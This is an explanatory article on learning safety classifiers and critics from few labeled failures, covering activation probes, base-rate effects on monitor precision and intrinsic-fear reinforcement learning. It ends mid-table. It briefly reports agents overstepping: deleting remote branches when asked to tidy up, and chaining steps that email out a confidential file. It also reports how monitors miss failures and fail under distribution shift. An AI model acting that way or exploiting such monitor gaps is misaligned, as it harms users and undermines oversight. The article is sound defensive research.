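# Learning to recognize catastrophic states from a handful of labeled failures

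## What does it mean to recognize a catastrophic state, and why are labels scarce?

Engineers often pair an automated system with a second program that monitors it for danger. A robot's monitor can cut the motors before the robot falls, and a monitor on an AI agent that writes software can block a command that would wipe a production database. If the monitor learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, it is a *safety classifier*, a model that scores whether the present state, action or text is unsafe. It needs safe examples as well as *labeled failures*, which are recorded cases that a person or a reliable check has marked as unsafe. Safe examples accumulate by the million, but there may be only fifty labeled failures, or only one. Researchers in robotics, language-model monitoring and reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and reward) have developed various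 ways to work with so few.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a catastrophe in 2016 as an event so bad that one occurrence is already too many. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, an agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did. A judge, such as a quality analyst, can look at any transcript and mark it catastrophic. The judge should do so only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation that people had a right to expect it to handle, so a car crushed by a collapsing bridge does not count. Developers can consult the judge during training, even about invented transcripts, but there is no time to do so on the road. A safety classifier is basically a learned imitation of the judge that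 is fast enough to run before each action.

The line between undesirable and catastrophic is partly a matter of choice. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophe in almost the same way, as behavior that must never occur in the real world, but a footnote classes a car hitting a pedestrian as merely undesirable and gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe. This choice affects what data is available, because accident records include collisions with pedestrians, but nobody will ever have a labeled example of the destruction of all life.

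Ordinary machine learning minimizes average error, which is the wrong target for catastrophes. If one action in 10,000 is a failure, a program that always answers "safe" is right 99.99% of the time but never detects a failure. The Alignment Research Center points out that when catastrophes are rare enough, even billions of samples may contain none, in which case the average error doesn't reflect them at all. Christiano scores the probability of a catastrophic transcript separately from the reward the agent earns when there is no catastrophe, so good performance in ordinary cases can't make up for a catastrophe.

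### Unsafe now, or heading there

A safety classifier scores the current moment. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), for instance, counted a simulated drive as a failure when the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. That threshold works as a label but comes too late to be a warning, since no car can stop in a tenth of a second. A *safety critic* estimates the chance of a later failure, given the present state, the action under consideration and the policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) that will be followed afterward. If a car is closing on the vehicle ahead in the rain and is about to speed up, the critic should already give it a high score a few seconds before it reaches that threshold. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, built something close to a safety critic. They recorded where a driving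 model's maneuvers differed from those of human drivers, then trained a second model that used the scene to predict these differences early enough to alert the person behind the wheel.

Coding agents raise the same pair of problems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's next command, then decides whether to let the command run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from an internal incident log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. Blocking that command requires judging only one action. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) opens with an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails the summary to an outside address. Each step looks acceptable by itself, but together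 they leak confidential information. A critic's estimate would have to rise when the agent opened the file while it had access to an email tool.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, distinguish a classifier from a critic by how each is trained. Let $I(s)$ equal 1 if state $s$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. A classifier estimates $I(s)$ and can be trained by plain supervised learning on single time steps. A critic estimates the probability that the system, after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, reaches some state where $I = 1$, so its training must also account for future steps. This probability depends on $\pi$. If the training data include an untrained robot's erratic actions, even a cautious action looks dangerous, because reckless ones followed it in the data.

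A classifier for explicit harm does not seem to work well as a critic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 paired ethical and unethical action sequences written by a language model. A monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict whether the sequence will become unethical. Guardrail models, which are off-the-shelf filters trained on explicit harm, reached average F1 scores of 0.18 to 0.26. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unethical sequences caught with the share of flags that are correct. Flagging every sequence would have scored 0.67. Human annotators reached 0.91, although the researchers had first excluded those who scored under 0.3.

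Dhodapkar and Pishori report a much better result for looking ahead. Their monitor tracks which data and tools an agent has touched and estimates the chance of a violation within the next few steps. In their test runs, it caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs, while a language model that judged each step alone caught 52.6% of the violations. But the type of task could account for nearly all of this. In their full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with 6 of 157 runs in debugging and system administration. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%).

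### Why there are so few labeled failures

Three different shortages hide behind the phrase "few labels", and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Labels are often scarce because the failures are rare. US roads had an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. At that rate, the first 200 million autonomous miles driven by the robotaxi company Waymo, which Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reported on in August 2026, would include about two deaths. Milder failures are more common but still rare. The driving system in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* crossed the 0.1-second threshold in roughly one simulation in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. To test its coding classifier, Anthropic had 10,000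 ordinary tool calls but only 52 real dangerous actions, because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and then somebody has to catch it and label it.

Other failures go unlabeled in the logs because recognizing them takes an expert. *PreAct-Bench* needed annotators with a background in the field for its law and cybersecurity cases, and even their agreement in cybersecurity was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The commands that users approve in everyday work are a poor source of "safe" labels, because users approve almost everything. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Of those testers, 13.6% rejected the command, while the auto-mode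 classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were busy coding and nobody had asked them to label anything, so their rejection rate doesn't measure careful review.

Some failures should not be collected as examples, because producing the example causes the harm. Srinivasan and colleagues note that learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states, and they suggest doing so where a failure does little harm, either with a person present, with the robot moving slowly, or in simulation. Existing records of incidents such as car accidents are another source. The vendor in Anthropic's study took a related precaution by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the command ran nothing dangerous.

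More traffic eventually yields more examples of rare failures, but it doesn't lower the hourly rate of the experts who label them. Where the failure itself is the harm, collecting more examples means allowing more harm.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe a "curse" that arises when the events of interest are so improbable, in an environment with so many variables, that most of the available data contain almost no information about them. In the perception systems of self-driving cars, they write, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while standard methods for imbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

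Their theorem concerns noise in training. A neural network learns by repeatedly estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters, from a batch of examples. Suppose failures have probability $p$ and only failures carry information about that direction. The safe examples then add scatter and nothing else. Under two assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all examples}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\,\sigma^2_{\text{failures only}}$$

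where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimate and the right-hand side keeps only the contributions of failures. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, the usual estimate is at least 10,000 times noisier in variance. At that rate a random batch of 1,000 examples contains no failure at all about nine times in ten.

The theorem assumes that the gradient's mean squared size is as large on failures as on everything else, and that the safe examples' contributions average out to zero. The second assumption suits Liu and Feng's application, training simulated traffic to provoke accidents, better than it suits a safety classifier, because a classifier has to learn a boundary and safe cases close to that boundary are informative. The theorem also assumes that someone has already identified the failures, and removing the noise does not add to the 52 examples.

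### Reading a detector's numbers

A detector usually produces a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. The *miss rate* is the share of real failures that score below the threshold, and *recall* is one minus the miss rate. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe cases that score above it. The two errors trade off. In Anthropic's classifier, a fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check on the actions the filter flagged reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17% (a loose estimate, given 52 cases).

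*AUROC* summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds as the chance that it scores a random failure higher than a random safe case. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The *base rate* is the share of cases in ordinary use that are failures. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the cases that a calibrated detector scores at 10% should be failures. A detector trained on equal numbers of failures and safe cases will overstate the danger in ordinary use until someone corrects its probabilities for the base rate.

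*Distribution shift*, a difference between the cases seen in training and in use, can make all of these less reliable. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies agents that an attacker redirects by planting instructions in the material they read. Detectors trained on one benchmark of such attacks had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on another, about what guessing would score. One of the same designs reached 0.996 when trained and tested on the second benchmark.

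Neither recall nor the false-alarm rate gives the share of alarms that are real, which is called *precision*. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, 1 in 10,000 of them a failure, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. There are 100 failures, and the monitor catches 90. There are also 999,900 safe actions, and 1% of them, 9,999, set off the alarm too. So 90 alarms out of 10,089 are real, which is under 1%. In general, with base rate $\pi$,

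$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would rise from 0.89% to only 0.99% if the monitor caught all 100 failures. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.009%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson likewise concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the performance of software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson also cites studies of plant operators which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

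Published test sets tend to make the problem hard to see because they contain so many failures. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 or more on a set of runs that was 87% failures. At a 1% failure rate, the precision of its combined detector falls to 0.06.

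How much false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. If an analyst has to review every alarm, 10,000 of them are unmanageable. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, so Anthropic can tolerate error rates that would make about 2% of alarms real at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

### What takes the place of real failures

The main families of methods differ in what they use where real failures run short, and in which shortage they ease.

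| Method | What it uses in place of more real failures | Shortage it mainly eases |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained representations | What a large model has already learned from other data, so that a few failures can place the boundary | Rarity |
| Safety critics | The steps that led up to each recorded failure | Rarity |
| Active labeling | Expert time, spent on the most informative cases | Cost of labels |
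| Simulators and world models (learned models that predict what follows from an action) | Failures that happen only in a computer | Harm, rarity |
| Written failures | Examples that people or language models compose | Harm, rarity |
| One-class learning | Normal behavior, with any departure from it treated as suspect | Rarity, harm |
| Positive-unlabeled learning | A large unlabeled record alongside some labeled members of one class | Cost of labels |

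## How much can a classifier learn from one to fifty labeled failures?

Suppose a company has recorded ten dangerous commands from its coding agent, seven of them from the same software project. A neural network trained from scratch starts with random parameters, and learning any pattern that separates the ten failures from the safe commands lowers its training error. The project's name separates them almost as well as the danger itself, and the length of the command might too. Ten examples are too few to rule out these coincidental patterns, so the network *overfits*, meaning it classifies the ten failures perfectly but misses an eleventh.

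Pretraining avoids much of this problem. A large language model has already learned from a lot of text, and its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally at each token (a word or part of a word), tend to differ between passages with different meanings. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged, so the ten failures are needed only to set the boundary between failures and non-failures.

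But even a simple probe is large compared with ten failures. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the simplest has 3,584 weights. A linear classifier with more weights than training examples can almost always separate them perfectly, even with random labels, so a perfect training score doesn't show that the probe has learned to recognize failures.

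How well a probe works depends on the activations it reads. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read simple facts, such as whether a robot's hand was holding something, from the part of the robot's control network that produces movements. The median AUROC was at least 0.997, compared with 0.51, about chance, on an untrained copy of the network. In the part that takes in the camera image and joint readings, probes on the untrained copy still reached 0.87, because the input already contains much of the answer.

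### Fitting a linear probe

To train a linear probe, a developer first runs the language model on every labeled case and saves the activations from one layer. Middle and late layers usually work best. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared layers of a GPT-4o model and got the best results about three quarters of the way through the model.

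A passage of 200 tokens produces 200 lists of numbers, but the probe takes only one as input. The developer can average the lists, take the largest value at each position in the lists, or keep only the last token's list. The last token is often a good choice because the model computes its activations from the whole passage. Tillman and Mossing found that using the last token alone worked better than averaging or taking the largest values.

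The final step is a logistic regression. Let $x_i$ be the pooled activations of case $i$, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ for a failure and $-1$ for a safe case. The probe's score is $\theta \cdot x_i + b$, and the software picks the weights $\theta$ and the offset $b$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \;+\; C\sum_i w_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(\theta\cdot x_i+b)}\right)$$

The sum grows when scores fall on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it. The first term penalizes large weights, and a smaller $C$ makes that penalty stronger. This *regularization* picks one boundary out of the many that separate the training data perfectly. If failures and safe cases lie far apart along some direction, small weights can produce a large gap in score, so the penalty favors that direction. In a good representation, that direction probably has more to do with danger than with the project's name.

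The factors $w_i$ compensate for the imbalance between classes. With ten failures and 1,750 safe cases, an unweighted sum barely changes if the probe gets all ten failures wrong. The "balanced" setting in the software library scikit-learn gives each case a weight of $n/(2n_k)$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $n_k$ the number in its class. The formula appears in a mailing-list thread, *question about class_weights in LogisticRegression* (2017). Here each failure gets a weight of 88 and each safe case about 0.5, so the weights in each class add up to 880. As with training on equal numbers, the probe's probabilities then need correcting for the base rate.

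### Ten failures and 1,750 safe cases

Developers with few labeled failures usually have plenty of safe cases, and it isn't obvious whether they should train on all of them or only as many as they have failures. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) compares the two options. Tyagi and Heimersheim presented an earlier version, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, at a 2025 workshop, so the language models they tested are from 2025 or earlier.

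Tyagi and Heimersheim trained 13 probe designs to detect failures from a model's activations in two tasks. In the spam task, the failures were spam emails from the Enron-Spam collection, and the model, Gemma-2-9B, only read text that other people wrote. In the honesty task, the failures were dishonest answers that Llama-3.3-70B itself gave on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. They trained every design on the same few failures, with either an equal number of safe cases or a large number (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty), and repeated this with ten random splits of the data.

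The table gives the average change from using the large number of safe cases, for the five designs with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 failures. The recall figures are for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 failures | Recall, 1–10 failures | AUROC, 50–150 failures | Recall, 50–150 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email spam | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
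| SMS spam, with probes trained on email | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra safe cases help when failures are very scarce, but the gain in AUROC is nearly gone by 50 to 150 failures. On text messages, which the probes had never seen in training, the extra cases lowered recall in both ranges. A developer who expects conditions to change shouldn't rely on the gain.

It may seem odd that safe cases help at all, since they contain no information about what failures look like. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens to an unweighted logistic regression when the number of safe cases grows without limit and the number of failures stays fixed. If the safe cases follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, the weights approach

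$$\theta = \Sigma_0^{-1}(\bar{x}-\mu_0)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the failures. The difference $\bar{x}-\mu_0$ points from the typical safe case to the average failure. Multiplying by $\Sigma_0^{-1}$ then shrinks the directions in which safe cases vary a lot anyway. If the ten failures happen to be long messages but safe messages come in all lengths, length ends up counting for little. Only $\bar{x}$ comes from the failures, and safe cases supply everything else.

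The failures affect the fitted weights only through their average position. Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of which were active against some target. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their average hardly changed the weights, apart from the offset.

The theorem explains the mechanism but doesn't guarantee the result for probes. It requires safe cases on every side of $\bar{x}$, and 1,750 points can't surround a point in 3,584 dimensions. Tyagi and Heimersheim also weighted the classes, which gives the failures' individual positions some influence again. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022) shows a further limit by calculating the noise that remains in $\theta$. When the safe cases are normally distributed, the variance of this noise grows exponentially with the number of standard deviations between the average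 failure and the safe mean. The weights therefore need far more safe cases to settle when the failures look very different from those cases.

The formula may also explain the text-message result. The 1,750 safe emails show how ordinary emails vary, and ordinary text messages vary in other ways.

### Adding machine-written failures

Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried adding synthetic failures to the real ones. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small language model, between 1 and 10 real spam emails and had it write more, five at a time, rejecting any batch that contained a duplicate. Doubling the number of failures this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average for the five best designs, roughly as much as doubling the number of real spam emails would have. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling the number of failures worked best.

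Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, especially with very few real emails to start from. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes had begun to fit the style of GPT-4o mini, and they found that some of the emails it wrote were near copies of each other. A probe that compares each case with the average failure got much worse, probably because repetitive examples pull the average toward themselves, while probes that used only a selected set of features kept improving even at twenty times.

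### Whether the activations already separate the concept

All of these results concern a concept that the model had no trouble with. Tyagi and Heimersheim call spam a relatively simple concept for modern language models and warn that success on it doesn't guarantee success on new and complex misbehavior. They also made the task easier by keeping only emails that Gemma classified correctly when prompted directly, because they wanted to test for a concept the model has. The same prompt would therefore have scored 100% on the remaining emails without a probe. The experiment measures how many examples it takes to locate something already in the activations. It doesn't test whether a probe could detect dangers that the model fails to recognize.

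Wu and Wei found that probes come close to their best performance with only 32 labels on several publicly available safety datasets. In many such datasets, a classifier can predict the label from the words alone, so Wu and Wei built harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that determines the label. One pair contains a request for a home printer that can make passable twenty-pound notes and the same request about stage money. In another dataset, a true statement about where someone served in the military is paired with a false one.

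On the true and false statements, probes on every model started near chance. Wu and Wei describe the error $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$ after $D$ labels as

$$E(D) = E_{\min} + (0.5 - E_{\min})\,\frac{D_0}{D + D_0}$$

where $E_{\min}$ is the error that remains with unlimited labels and $D_0$ is the number of labels that covers half the distance from guessing to that floor. For the smallest model they tested in the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion parameters, $D_0$ is 8,200. For the largest, with 72 billion, it is 240. With 50 labels, half of them false statements, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.58 for the large model and 0.50 for the small one. With a million labels they reached 0.94 and 0.82. Fifty labels are therefore close to useless for this concept, even with a large model.

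These numbers come from an elaborate probe that reads every layer at every token. The simple last-token probe does better when labels are few. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it outperformed the elaborate one until about 9,100 labels. Wu and Wei always used equal numbers from each class, so they didn't test whether having many more safe cases would have helped.

When Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion parameters upward, larger models also tended to need fewer failures. The trend was uneven, and on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the one with 4 billion. Wu and Wei found a similar trend across five model families, which is encouraging for monitoring newer models. A handful of failures can be enough when the activations separate a concept cleanly, and Fabien Roger got a useful probe from a single example.

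A developer can also change the activations to suit the task. Tillman and Mossing added a question after each passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of the question. The question should lead the model to gather information relevant to the answer at that position. The method's advantage over ordinary probing was largest when labels were few. It requires extra computation for each case, whereas ordinary probing reuses activations the model has already computed.

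But a developer who asks the model the question also gets its yes-or-no answer, which requires no labeled failures. Tillman and Mossing found that answer hard to beat with probes trained on little data. The clear exception was detecting the model's own factual errors, where every kind of probe did much better given enough examples. They also found that putting up to 32 labeled examples in the prompt didn't help, and tended to make the answers worse for violence and harassment. With ten failures, then, a sensible first step is to ask the model and check whether a probe does better.

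When labeled failures are few, there is little reason to prefer *sparse autoencoders* to a plain probe. These networks rewrite activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some researchers hoped they would reduce the number of labels needed, because if one feature already stood for deception, say, a few examples should be enough to find it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification tasks with as few as 2 training examples, and in a separate test with failures making up as little as 5% of the data. Adding these features to a set of ordinary methods gave no improvement on average. Tillman and Mossing got better results by taking each feature's largest value over the whole passage, but mostly when they had plenty of labels.

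### How much each failure contains

Datasets with the same number of failures can differ greatly in what was recorded. Ahmed and colleagues built a failure detector for robot arms. It applies logistic regression to features from inside the network that controls the arm, and tracks how those features change over time. It worked well in simulation, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00 for a control network called OpenVLA. On a physical robot, which ran a different network, it scored 0.70 on putting a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 on stacking cups. The small amount of data is the most obvious possible explanation for the lower scores, since the robot had only 11 failed and 8 successful attempts at the stove task, and 14 failed and 8 successful attempts at stacking cups.

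To test this, Ahmed and colleagues drew random subsets of the simulated attempts with those counts and scored each attempt with a detector trained on the others in its subset. The median AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00. They also retrained the robot's detectors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts, and the detectors did not improve with more attempts.

The paper attributes the difference between the simulated and physical results to how the failures were recorded. Simulated failures continued until the time limit, so about 65% of their frames came after the mistake. On the physical robot, an operator stopped the arm about two seconds after the mistake, so only 9 to 14% of frames came after it. The explanation is plausible, but the two settings also differ in their tasks and control networks. Ending the simulated recordings two seconds after the mistake would test it more directly.

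The classifiers trained on small subsets also relied on the full data. Ahmed and colleagues took the features from a sparse autoencoder they had fitted to millions of activation vectors, and used the simulator's labels of what the arm was doing to choose among them. Neither step used failure labels. Like the language-model experiments, the test therefore supports the conclusion that a few failures can be enough to train the last step of a detector when the earlier steps are built with other data.

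Variety matters as well as length, because ten recordings of the same mistake may teach a classifier little more than one would. All 14 failures with the cups came from one arrangement of the objects. The best detector caught all six failures on the second cup but missed all four on the first, because those ended before the robot's arm reached any state the detector had learned to recognize. Owen's formula suggests the same problem for probes. If nine failures are of one kind and one is of another, their average is close to the first kind, and adding safe cases doesn't change that average.

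### Choosing settings without spending failures

Training the classifier also requires choosing the layer, the pooling method and the value of $C$, usually by holding back part of the labeled data and keeping the settings that score best on it. With ten failures, holding back five halves the number left for training, and the score on those five is too noisy to be much use. If one of them moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUROC changes by 0.2, which is more than four times the gain from 1,750 safe emails.

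Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore used no validation set in their main results and fixed the settings in advance, with $C = 1$ for the linear probes. This is realistic, but it complicates their comparison because $C$ multiplies a sum over all cases in the formula above. With ten failures, the class weights add up to 1,760 in the large training set and 20 in the balanced one, so the same $C$ makes the penalty on large values of the probe's weights 88 times weaker relative to the data. This difference could account for some of the measured gain for linear probes. Tuning $C$ separately for each training set would remove it, but that takes more labeled failures. When they did tune $C$, they used a separate pool that they didn't count toward the ten.

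Settings from other work are only a rough guide. Tillman and Mossing got their best results on raw activations with $C = 0.001$, a thousand times smaller. The right value depends partly on the scale of the activations and the number of cases.

Trying many detector designs and reporting the best one is risky with so little data. Ahmed and colleagues chose several designs before fitting any of them, then singled out the one that scored best on the physical robot. On the stove task, that design had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.70 for their main design and 0.68 for another. With only 19 attempts, some of that spread is luck, so 0.84 is probably too high.

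A safer option is to choose the layer, pooling and $C$ on a related task with thousands of labels, then apply them unchanged to the ten real failures. Wu and Wei similarly used results from smaller models to predict that the elaborate probe would overtake the simple one at 9,300 labels on a 32-billion-parameter model, and the measured figure was 9,100. How well the choices transfer depends on how closely the related task resembles the real one, which ten failures are also too few to determine.

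## How does a safety critic turn a few failures into early warnings?

A safety critic learns from the steps leading up to a failure as well as from the failure itself, so one failure can supply many training examples and the warning can come while there is still time to act. For example, if a robot falls over at step 300, the recording contains one labeled failure and 299 unlabeled steps, which include the mistake that caused the fall. Developers can either label a fixed number of steps before each failure as dangerous or train the critic to pass its estimate of risk backward from the failure, one step at a time.

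### Why a deep Q-network forgets rare failures

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, set out to stop agents from repeating the same disastrous mistakes. (An early version of the paper appeared in 2016.) They studied deep Q-networks, or DQNs, which are neural networks that estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate toward the target

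$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent just received, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less.

A DQN usually trains on a replay buffer, a store of its recent experience. Suppose the agent's world contains a cliff. Early in training it often falls off, so the buffer contains plenty of falls. As the agent improves, safe experience replaces them. The network uses the same parameters for every state, so training on safe states also changes its value estimates at the cliff's edge, and the buffer no longer contains falls to correct them. Eventually the network again assigns a high value to stepping off, and the agent falls. A bigger penalty for falling doesn't help, because the penalty leaves the buffer with the fall. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, since falls become an ever smaller share of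 it.

*Trial without Error* (2017) found signs of the same forgetting in a different kind of agent. The agent played the video game Pong while a blocker, trained to imitate a human overseer, stopped its catastrophic actions. Even after mastering the game, the agent attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 when learning was switched off, and to zero when the agent also always took its top-rated action. When the agent always took that action but kept learning, the rate was 0.079, so random exploration can't explain the attempts. The probability that the agent assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

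### Labeling the steps before a failure

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network with its own permanent memory. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last $k$ states into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The number $k$ is the *fear radius*. The danger buffer can keep everything because catastrophes are rare. The second network, $F(s)$, is an ordinary classifier that trains on equal numbers of danger and safe states. Its score then lowers the DQN's target:

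$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent now receives this penalty for approaching catastrophic states, even long after the last failure has left the replay buffer.

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to provoke forgetting. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves 0.01 left or right each turn with some random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. Going past either end is fatal, so the player should climb toward the top and step back when it gets too close to the edge. An ordinary DQN learns this quickly, but with continued training it ends up always moving right. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped dying within 14 runs.

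In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, performance depended heavily on the radius. An ordinary DQN settled into a steady rate of failure. With intrinsic fear and a small radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave nonzero scores at exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave scores of 0.1 to 0.5. These scores would make sense if similar states ended up in both buffers, because a slightly tilted pole sometimes falls and sometimes recovers. When Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20, intrinsic fear far outperformed the ordinary DQN.

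Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time available, but the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward and died less often. In Seaquest, it earned more reward but died about as often, and they suspect that it was trading lives for points. An agent can always make that trade when the penalty is part of the reward, which is why Christiano scored catastrophes separately.

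The penalty could also steer the agent away from the best strategy. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, an accurate fear model lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the fear factor. Average reward can't fall by more than 1, so with a fear factor of 40 the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below 2.5%. Adventure Seeker gives the highest rewards right beside the danger zone, so the bound may not be much use there.

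Remembering the failures isn't enough. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often when training an ordinary DQN, but it did no better. They give no figures, but this fits the Cart-Pole result, where a warning helped only if it came early enough.

A fixed radius marks every state in the window before a failure as equally dangerous, even if the robot was fine until the last three steps. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, reduce this problem by giving unsafe labels less weight the further they are from the failure. They keep the separate buffers but train several critics and rely mostly on the more pessimistic ones. They also use the critics to adjust the robot's actions directly instead of penalizing them.

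Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested it with stronger pushes and on uneven terrain. A window of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to be too cautious, which made the robot less successful in some conditions. The right window probably depends on how long a recovery takes, and a developer with only a few failures has little data for choosing it.

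All of these agents could fail in simulation as often as necessary. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) came closer to learning from few labels in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. They trained a fear signal on 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching a fatal state and 38 harmless ones, so the learning agent didn't have to die first. In a simulated street scene with a limit of 150 steps, episodes lasted 135 steps on average at the best setting, compared with 115 without the fear signal. They lasted only 108 at the strictest threshold for triggering the fear penalty. Average reward was at most 0.001 with the fear signal and zero without it, so the agents hardly ever completed the task.

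### Passing the label back one step at a time

Srinivasan and colleagues avoid the fixed window by defining the danger of an action through the danger of what comes next:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the action causes a failure} \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy takes in the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. (Srinivasan and colleagues count the failure one step later, which multiplies every value by $\gamma$.) The recursion is the same kind a DQN uses, with failure in place of reward.

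Take a corridor of five states with a drop at state 5. The only recording shows a robot moving right from state 1 until it falls, and the label on the fall is the only label. The critic starts with zeros everywhere and uses a discount of 0.9. Each pass through the recording updates the value of moving right, using the values from the pass before:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
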